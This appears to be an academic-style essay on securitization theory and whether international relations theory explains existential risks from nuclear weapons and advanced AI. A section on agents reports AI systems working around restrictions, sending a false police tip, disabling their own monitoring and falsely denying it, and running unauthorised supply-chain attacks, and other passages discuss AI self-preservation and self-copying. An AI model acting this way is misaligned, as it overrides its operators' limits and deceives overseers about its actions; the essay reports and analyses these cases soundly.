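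Terrorists killed about 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, while road crashes killed about 42,000 Americans that year. President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the nation and its way of life. Congress and most of the public agreed, and the government went to war, held prisoners without trial and expanded surveillance. Nobody has securitized road crashes in this way, so governments deal with them through ordinary measures such as speed limits and seat belts.

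In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the state was in danger. The theory can therefore help explain why people did or did not treat nuclear war as an emergency, but it cannot establish whether they were right. Waever also warned that governments could use security claims to expand their power.

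Early work on securitization mostly concerned states and similar groups that see one another as friends or enemies. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Waever (2009) added the idea of macrosecuritization, which happens above that level when one overarching threat gives many smaller securitizations a common frame. During the Cold War, for example, governments in Washington, Bonn and Seoul faced different enemies but presented them all as part of one struggle against communism.

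The referent object in that case was the "free world", so macrosecuritization does not have to be on behalf of humanity. Buzan and Waever thought states and civilisations last better as referent objects than humanity does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest this is because states and civilisations, unlike humanity, have human rivals to define themselves against.

### Sears's two narratives

Sears asked why attempts to securitize threats to humanity so often fail. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard called for extraordinary action to save humanity, and states then did too little to reduce the danger. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so in his account the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, two narratives compete for the great powers' attention.

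| | Humanity securitization | National securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Who must survive | Humankind | The nation |
| What threatens them | The weapon or technology itself | A rival state |
| What to do | Mutual restraint and shared control | Arm, keep secrets and stay ahead |

Sears names three variables that affect which narrative prevails:

- *The stability of the distribution of power.* A government that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to fear restraint.
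- *Domestic securitizing actors.* Generals, weapons laboratories, scientists and others compete to persuade audiences at home, and their power and interests differ.
- *Leaders' beliefs.* A president may fear a weapon more than the country that is building it, or the reverse.

When these conditions favour national securitization, leaders fear the rival more than they fear the threat to humanity, and macrosecuritization fails.

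The race between states A and B shows how a narrative could have this effect. Getting ahead was worth 10 units, and when each racer added 5 percentage points to the risk, both states held back if each would lose more than 200 units in a catastrophe. If both governments come to see falling behind as a threat to national survival, and the value of getting ahead doubles to 20 units, that threshold rises to 400. States that expect to lose 300 units in a catastrophe will then race, although they think it is just as likely and as bad as before.

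### Atomic energy, biological weapons and AI

Sears's first case covers attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He hoped this would prevent an arms race, but they refused. In March 1946 American officials and scientists produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. The report's stated aim was to protect mankind "from the evils of atomic warfare", which is close to pure humanity securitization.

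The Baruch Plan, which built on this report, put inspections before disarmament, and the Soviet Union replied with a proposal to ban the bomb first and discuss controls later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan that December, but it stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Congress had already forbidden officials to share atomic secrets even with Britain. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

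All three of Sears's variables seem to have favoured national securitization. The war had destroyed German and Japanese power, and the Americans had a nuclear monopoly that they expected to lose. Scientists who wanted international control had much less influence than generals and officials. The 2026 post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for control, and Stalin as unlikely ever to have considered it.

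The second case is the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain proposed in 1968 that states ban biological weapons without waiting for agreement on chemical ones. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme. He warned publicly that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, but according to his speechwriter William Safire, he said privately that the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. It banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded the programme that later leaked anthrax.

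It is hard to say which narrative won. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that states first gave up biological weapons for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the United States wanted to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries. If they are right, national securitization contributed to one of the best results in the history of disarmament. Sears's defenders can answer that the Soviet government never came to fear the weapons more than it feared the United States, which would explain why it cheated. Both readings fit the facts, and the convention was probably a partial success.

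AI is the third case. In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking introduced a wide audience to the idea that AI might end the human race. The following year, thousands of people, including many researchers, signed an open letter on AI safety. Governments mostly talked about competition. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month in which, according to Lecavalier (2023), Sears defended the dissertation. By then AI was clearly being treated more as a matter of national security than as a threat to humanity.

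### Whether three cases are enough

Only two of the three cases had ended when Sears wrote, and the result of one is disputed. All three variables also favored the same outcome in 1946, so the case cannot show which of them mattered. To separate their effects, Sears would need cases such as one where power was stable but leaders were hostile.

Sears's dissertation discusses seven further cases more briefly, including nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter and global warming. Some of these count as at least partial successes, which helps because a study of failures alone could not show why states succeed in some cases and fail in others.

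It is also hard to tell which narrative prevailed. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* criticises studies in this tradition for following no standardised method. If a scholar decides that national securitization won because no treaty followed, the theory can never be proved wrong. The scholar has to judge the narratives from speeches and documents written before the outcome, ideally without knowing how the case ended. Sears's finding about great-power consensus is also close to a truism, since an effective arms treaty needs the consent of the states that have the arms. The theory's claims about its three variables are more informative because they could turn out to be false.

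A simpler theory, that states give up what they do not much need, fits most of the same cases. Nixon's generals had little use for biological weapons, and chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. States had more need of the atomic bomb, which had just helped end a world war, and of fossil fuels, which ran the world economy.

The best cases for deciding between these theories are those in which rivals gave up something valuable. In 1987, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including some they had recently deployed at great expense. The missiles were as useful as before, but Gorbachev's beliefs about security differed greatly from his predecessors'. This supports Sears, though it is one case, and Soviet economic trouble also played a part. Sears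 has good evidence that national rivalry can defeat efforts to protect humanity, but much less evidence for how each variable affects the result.

### Other explanations for the failure

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, attribute states' inaction to ideas about time. To call something an existential threat is to say that humanity's time could run out, but sovereign states, they argue, depend on the assumption that time will go on indefinitely while states compete. A government that accepted that a threat was existential would have to ask whether humanity could safely remain divided into sovereign states.

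Most governments avoid the question by "eternalizing" the danger, which means reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with for ever. Some strategists, such as Kahn, denied that even a full nuclear war would end civilisation. Others hoped for a technical solution, such as Reagan's planned missile shield. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find the same tendency in the atomic negotiations of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

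Their best evidence comes from campaigners. In 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in a manifesto that war could end the human race and said that abolishing it would require limits on national sovereignty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which emphasises the suffering the weapons cause, promoted a treaty that leaves sovereignty largely intact.

The American writer Jonathan Schell, who warned of human extinction in 1982, later argued that states could disarm without a world government. Uchaev and Kvartalnov attribute this change to practical politics. They also find that medieval empires such as Charlemagne's drew support from the belief that the world would soon end, while early modern England banned apocalyptic prophecy. They acknowledge that China, ancient Egypt and pre-Christian Rome built empires without that belief.

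This explanation also does not easily account for cases where states succeed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase down the gases that damage the ozone layer but struggled over the climate, even though the system of sovereign states was the same. Sears can explain such differences more easily, because the narratives can change while the system stays the same. Uchaev and Kvartalnov better explain why national securitization starts with an advantage.

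Lewis-Jones offers a psychological explanation in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. If nuclear states cared most about survival, Lewis-Jones argues, they would not rely on deterrence, which puts their survival at risk. Lewis-Jones concludes that they care more about ontological security, their stable sense of identity. Being a nuclear power is part of how they see themselves, and so is having an enemy. The United States, for example, defined itself partly by its opposition to the Soviet Union. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", yet both countries continued to rely on deterrence.

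Lewis-Jones hopes this need for a stable identity could also lead states to reduce the danger. Liberal states could come to see that threatening mass slaughter contradicts their values, and great powers could seek "common security", meaning security with their rivals instead of against them. The draft paper *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* adds that any attempt to securitize humanity must overcome the securitization that sustains deterrence.

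States may keep nuclear weapons simply because they believe disarming would be more dangerous. If a government thinks deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, but that disarming alone would carry a 2 per cent chance of a devastating attack, it will keep its weapons to survive. Its estimates may be wrong, but attachment to its identity is not needed to explain the choice. In practice, it is hard to tell whether security or identity explains a government's decision. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when apartheid was ending and the government saw itself differently, but Cuban troops were also leaving Angola and the military threat was fading.

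A third explanation is technological lock-in, which does not depend on ideas about time or on national identity. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies and alliances depend on it, and it is hard to remove.

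Most of the expected harm also falls on later generations. At a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, a president who serves four years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before one happens. The next president can make the same calculation. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* cites 1986 research in which many Americans saw nuclear war as a problem for the distant future that they could do nothing about. The post argues that the same could happen with spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and possibly with AI, if each step towards more powerful systems seems safe enough on its own.

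Lock-in is a better explanation for why governments did not reverse the failure of 1946 than for the failure itself, because very few bombs existed then. It is also incomplete, since the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak.

### How governments and experts talk about AI

Sears finished the dissertation just before ChatGPT made advanced AI a subject of everyday politics. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company executives, including some who ran the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity.

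Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 such speech acts from American government bodies, technical experts and news media, and sorted the passages by theme. Most of the technical organisations spoke for humanity. Government bodies mostly spoke for the nation, but in two ways. Some used the language of threat, in which speakers name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional measures. Others used the language of risk, in which speakers look for conditions that could cause harm and try to manage them through regulation.

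A report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, mentions China 696 times. About 11 per cent of the report's coded passages concern militarization and 3 per cent concern regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under 2 per cent concern militarization and 20 per cent concern regulation. The documents do differ, but a commission on national security could hardly have ignored China. The sample is also small and includes no speakers from China, although Sears's theory is about what happens among the great powers.

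The more important finding is that national securitization does not always work against humanity. If a government makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it also keeps those models from terrorists. If it requires screening of orders for dangerous DNA to protect its own citizens, everyone else is safer too. Sears's two narratives combine a choice about whom to protect with a choice about what to fear, and the two can come apart:

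| | Fear of a rival | Fear of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the nation | Build AI before China does | Screen DNA orders to protect citizens |
| Protect humanity | Win the race so that free countries shape the future | Agree worldwide limits on dangerous AI |

Whether rival governments cooperate may depend more on what they fear than on whom they want to protect. If both fear a technology, they have a reason to cooperate even if each cares only about its own citizens. But they can still end up racing to develop it if each expects the other to cheat.

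Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) belongs mostly on the left-hand side of the table. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. But Aschenbrenner also took the danger of losing control seriously, and thought that a lead of one or two years over China would let the United States pause for perhaps six months at the critical stage to work on safety.

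Critics who draw on Sears reply that calling AI a race for national survival helps create the race. They also doubt that officials would ever use a lead to make AI safer, because a government that treats its lead as essential to survival will always want a bigger one. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" although the United States was ahead. If AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner thought, rivals might also attack the United States before it finished building such a system.

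Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that the poor record of national securitization does not make humanity securitization achievable, and that national security officials may be the only people with enough influence to get anything done. The critics are right that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with hardly any argument. Whether racing is still the safer choice depends largely on whether China would accept and observe limits, and cases from the 1940s and 1970s cannot settle that. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to develop AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

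National security officials seem to worry about the technology much more than such plans suggest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, carried out for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between April and July 2026. Eighty-seven per cent of them had worked for the US government. Asked about threats from advanced AI, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries among their top three, while 39 per cent chose humans gradually ceding control to AI systems. That fits Sears's claim that fear of a rival tends to win, although the question was about threats to US national security, which made that answer more likely.

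The same people gave a median probability of 33 per cent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. A majority also expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

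Many of these respondents fear both China and the technology, so persuading them that AI is dangerous may not be the main obstacle. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents saw no institution able to act on a warning that control was slipping. Sears's three variables are mostly about whether leaders want to act, and leave out whether a government has anyone who can. However, the sample was not random, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

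### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss the danger directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

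Other governments tried to move faster. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

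Sears would have expected much of this. Guterres has as good a claim as anyone to speak for humanity, but he cannot make states do anything. The two countries that matter most did not join the Paris Call, and their own talks produced no public commitment that would slow either down.

The talks between Washington and Beijing fit less well with Sears's contrast between great-power consensus and rivalry, because the United States and China now have some of both. Their leaders are competing hard over AI while also talking about keeping it under control. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1963, when they set up a hotline because both feared an accidental war, and then kept building missiles. A channel for AI incidents could likewise prevent a disaster without ending the competition over AI.

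Companies also matter more for AI than they did in Sears's two earlier cases, because private companies build most of the leading AI systems, whereas governments owned the atomic and biological weapons programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic can accept outside testing without waiting for a treaty, but they have commercial reasons to keep racing whatever Trump and Xi decide.

A better test of Sears's theory would be whether either government accepts a limit that might cause it to lose the lead, such as a cap on the computing power used to train AI, with inspectors to check it. If both accepted such a limit while their rivalry remained as intense as it is now, the theory would need revision.

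## Advanced AI as a test of the argument

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. States could use it against one another or race to build it first, with people still giving the orders. Or an AI system could act in ways that nobody ordered and nobody can stop, which ÓhÉigeartaigh considers the scenario most directly linked to human extinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether each proposal treats humans, AI systems or some combination of them as the relevant actor. IR scholars have rarely had to ask this, because the actors in their theories are people or groups of people.

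### Which assumptions of IR theory hold

| Assumption | States use AI or race for it | An AI system escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| States are the main actors | Mostly holds, though companies build the systems | Fails for the system, holds for the governments that have to respond |
| Actors want to survive | Holds | May hold, if surviving helps the system reach its goal |
| Fear of retaliation restrains attackers | Holds if the victim can identify the attacker | Doubtful |
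| Weaker powers can balance a stronger one | Holds unless one state gets far ahead | Fails if the system greatly outclasses people |
| No authority can enforce rules on states | Holds | Holds, and makes a joint response harder |

A runaway AI system might behave in ways a realist would recognize. Bostrom has argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once someone switches it off. Waltz made much the same argument about states. But a conquering state usually wants subjects who can farm, pay taxes and serve in the army. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would have no such reason to keep people alive.

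Deterring an advanced AI system would be hard, though perhaps not impossible. People could threaten to destroy the data centres it runs on, but they would have to know where those were. A system that had copied itself to computers in a dozen countries would have something like a second-strike force, and carrying out the threat might require the consent of each government.

Companies complicate matters further. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No government had ordered the breach, and the company responsible was based in an allied country. If Chinese military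 hackers had done it, Australian diplomats would have known whom to blame and roughly how to respond.

The two routes can also combine. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on cooperation in AI governance, describes a "race to the bottom" in which countries neglect AI safety so that their own companies can thrive. If this race led to a system nobody could control, IR theory would explain how the danger arose, even if not what the system did next.

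### What AGI would change between states

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers what a state could do with an AGI that obeyed it. Weisiger expects real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate, because war limits what intelligence or speed can achieve.

Suppose an army can attack through either of two mountain passes, and the defender can hold only one. If the defender chooses at random, the attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent its commander is. Weisiger argues more generally that competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 succeeded partly because the Allies misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had worked it out sooner, they could have cut off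 the German army. An AGI might have found the best available gamble, but it could still have lost.

The example assumes that the attacker cannot see which pass the defender has chosen. With good enough surveillance, the attacker could, and the random choice would be useless. Weisiger replies that every such advantage provokes a response. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Anything that gives one army a large advantage becomes the other army's first target, so a force built around AI would depend on how fast factories could replace its machines.

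Weisiger also thinks nuclear weapons would continue to protect their owners' core interests, because they are easier to hide than to find. Some arithmetic supports this. If a state hides 300 warheads separately and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. But warheads share hiding places, such as submarines. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, and Britain usually has just one missile submarine on patrol. A 10 per cent chance of losing several cities might still deter any sane leader, but Weisiger's claim is safer for the United States and Russia than for Britain.

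Weisiger concludes that the advantages of getting AGI first are limited, and that states have little reason to start a war to stop a rival from getting it. In the race between states A and B, this would mean that the gain from getting ahead is small, which would make it easier to hold back. As Weisiger acknowledges, the conclusion helps only if governments believe it. It also does not address the risk of losing control of AGI, which a state could face even if it gained little from the technology.

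Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that conventional strategic frameworks cannot contain AGI and that competition over it is a contest for the future of civilisation. The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which American and Chinese AGI systems that cannot directly harm people destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, returning humanity to seventeenth-century conditions overnight.

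That outcome would meet Sears's definition of an existential threat. But the story depends on the United States handing its whole defence to a machine because the machine asks for it, and that is the decision that most needs explaining. Zweibelson's advice, which includes winning the race, is also more conventional than the diagnosis.

### Whether a treaty could restrain a superintelligence

A few writers have tried to extend IR theory to the AI system itself. They start from "conforming instrumentalism", the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla's explanation of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. Mantilla found in the archives that officials weighed their countries' interests but also wanted their countries to be seen as civilised. Supporters of a proposed Universal Global Peace Treaty think that states would join for the same mix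 of reasons, and that the treaty would make a pre-emptive strike on a country close to superintelligence less likely.

They also hope that a superintelligence would respect the treaty, either because the treaty shows what humanity wants or because breaking it would bring disapproval. On this view, an AI system that shared the outlook of Iceland, which has no army, would tend to refuse orders to fight, but Iceland is unlikely to build such a system.

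The argument is reasonable for states, though the Geneva Conventions only required them to fight more humanely. A ban on war would require much more, and most of the great powers that fought the Second World War had signed one in 1928. The argument is weak for machines. Disapproval works on governments because they need allies and trading partners, and because some officials are capable of shame, but a system powerful enough to threaten everyone might not need anything from others. A treaty could affect AI more directly by requiring companies to train their systems to obey certain rules, but only if the training worked.

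### Lindsay's case against the alarm

Jon Lindsay, an IR scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that all this concern about superintelligence is misplaced. The argument of Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, comes to this:

1. Stories about AGI contradict themselves, so people can use them to support any conclusion.
2. Technology companies and defence agencies gain from the alarm.
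3. Judgement depends on values and commitments, and machines have none.

Lindsay therefore concludes that the chance of a single system exceeding people in every cognitive area by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is "approximately zero". Lindsay worries more about officials who trust AI too much and about a financial crash when investors stop believing in it.

Lindsay's main example of contradiction is a book by Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives, in which AI brings both order and chaos. In their account, leaders can no longer trust their best intelligence, yet machines kill with great precision. Those two claims are compatible, since a missile can precisely hit a building that was targeted because of a false report. Even if the argument were contradictory, it would only fail to support its conclusion, which could still be true.

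The point about interests is valid but limited. Lindsay cites a forecast of 3 trillion dollars of investment in American data centres by 2029, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the prophecy of superintelligence a strategy for power. But companies also gain when customers think their products are safe. Interests can therefore encourage doubt about a risk as well as alarm, as Ross suggested about the weapons laboratories that question nuclear winter. These interests are a good reason to seek evidence from people who do not sell AI.

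### Tests of capability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in.

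Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The designers had planted no weakness for the models to find, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost 168 dollars.

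The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none of the hardest. Its predecessor solved 17 per cent of the hard challenges. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

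These results are strongest in the area Weisiger named as the most plausible exception to the limits on AGI. They do not undermine Weisiger's further point that a hacker, human or otherwise, cannot reliably break into a system with no outside connection.

They are harder to reconcile with Lindsay, who argues that technology cannot automate the whole cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. People chose the goal in AISI's test, so Lindsay can still say that machines do not set their own aims. But the models made every decision for the next 15 hours, and an army whose officers chose only the objective would likewise have automated a great deal.

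### Agents that ignored their instructions

Lindsay's third premise draws on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". This may well be true, but if advanced AI has no commitments to anyone, that is a reason to worry about giving it power. People who fear losing control of AI do not usually imagine that it hates them. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's scenario, people die because the system is indifferent to whether they survive.

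Several published cases show current systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police system marked the tip as spam, but two months passed before anyone detected and reported the incident.

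Fortune also counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring systems, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

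These cases show that the companies cannot yet make their agents obey reliably, and sometimes take months to notice when an agent has disobeyed. Most of the cases did little damage, and none shows a system trying to seize power. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many times agents ran without incident.

### Forecasts and their critics

Lindsay's estimate of the odds has held up least well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Lindsay's definition of AGI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that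 measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. That is a reason to distrust the model, though it underestimated the speed-up. The group also campaigns for a pause in AI development, so it has a stake in the debate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. But even if the group's lowest figure were ten times too high, the chance would still be 3.5 per cent in little more than a year. Lindsay's claim runs to 2041, so "approximately zero" is no longer a defensible estimate.

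Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the same ideas more carefully. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treated machines as rivals of humans, assumed that they would become conscious, or attached precise probabilities to guesses. Some of the predictions are too far apart to all rest on good evidence. One paper suggested that language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

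The criticism applies less well to the evidence available in 2026. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out most tests of current models. Loss of control also does not require consciousness, since an agent can disable its monitoring without it. Their most useful finding for IR is that almost none of the papers covered the companies, chip supplies and geopolitical conflicts on which advanced AI depends. They offer this as a reason for doubt, but it is also a good reason for more IR scholars to study the subject.

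Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between alarm and dismissal. They expect AI to transform society and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations can adapt than on AI's capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of them had earlier objected to thinking of AI as something like a separate species. They want many defences against its dangers and call resilience the most neglected.

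Organisations' slowness to change protects against some dangers better than others. A hospital may need years to reorganise itself around AI, which delays the benefits. An attacker does not have to wait for the reorganisation, and the hospital's old computers make the attack easier. Organisations can also remove this protection by giving AI agents access to their systems because competitors have done so. Building resilience still makes sense for anyone unsure which kind of catastrophe to expect, since offline backups and food reserves help whether the attacker is a state or an AI.

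### From capability to extinction

To cause human extinction through loss of control, an AI system would have to be able to overpower people, act against their wishes, avoid being stopped, and then kill everyone or leave too few survivors to recover. AISI's results and the forecasts bear on capability. The published incidents bear on whether systems act against people's wishes. Because people were slow to notice them, the incidents also bear slightly on whether anyone would stop such a system. Nothing that happened in 2026, including the 168-dollar break-in to a company network, shows how a system would kill 8 billion people, some of them on remote islands with little technology.

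The missing step does not make the danger negligible. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 per cent chance of AI far more capable than people this century, a 10 per cent chance of then losing control of it for good, and a 5 per cent chance that such a loss would lead to extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.45 per cent, which is above the 0.3 per cent at which the expected deaths from extinction match those from all the world's organised violence. If the chance that losing control leads to extinction is 1 per cent instead, the overall chance falls to 0.09 per cent. The case for giving AI priority over war on these grounds therefore depends heavily on the step from loss of control to extinction, which has the least evidence.

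### The four claims about IR

If the people who run an AI system can always direct it and shut it down, the attention claim still holds, because states would still have nuclear weapons and would have controllable AI as well. A government with sole control of a superintelligence might also be able to impose a permanent tyranny. The explanation claim is especially strong in this case, because IR theories were made to explain arms races, deterrence and bargaining.

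Controllable AI would add little support to the revision claim, which would still rest on nuclear weapons, and realists have reasonable replies about those. IR scholars would need to give companies a larger place in their theories. One or two companies might have the destructive capacity that Sears required of a great power, though Sears applied the term only to states.

If AI proves uncontrollable, the attention claim is stronger, but IR theory explains only the approach to disaster, such as why governments raced or refused inspections. The revision claim gets its best support here, because something that is neither a state nor a group of people would hold power in world politics. Nobody could revise the theory if the system killed everyone, so revision would matter most if AI systems escaped control and people survived alongside them. People might then bargain over electricity, for example,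 with something that has no territory or citizens. Constructivists might adapt most easily, since they already hold that actors learn their interests from others, and current AI systems learn from human writing.

The duty claim needs its moral premise either way, but what scholars could usefully do would differ. If engineers can make AI controllable, much of the work of preventing a catastrophe falls to them. If they cannot, the only protection left is for no one to build it, which requires rivals to trust one another or verify compliance. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the group's earlier plan, in which the United States and China would pause together for a couple of years, to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside self-interest for the sake of humanity. IR scholars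 have studied for decades why leaders rarely do that and what was different the few times they came close.

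## Whose survival is meant by the survival of humanity

Even a leader who set aside self-interest for the sake of humanity would have to decide what humanity needed, and people disagree about that. Some critics think "humanity" is too broad a category because it groups together people who face very different dangers, while others object that it leaves out every other species. An objection might count against studying existential risk, against securitizing it, or only against a particular policy. Rejecting worldwide surveillance as a defence against extinction, for instance, is not in itself a reason to stop studying extinction.

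### Unequal danger and unequal blame

Hobson and Corry make three objections to Sears's plan to put humankind at the centre of security policy. The first is to the word "humanity". Colonisers often denied that the people they conquered were fully human, classed them with nature as "savages", and used violence in the name of civilisation. Even when the word includes everyone, it can hide who creates a danger and who suffers from it, an objection Considine also makes.

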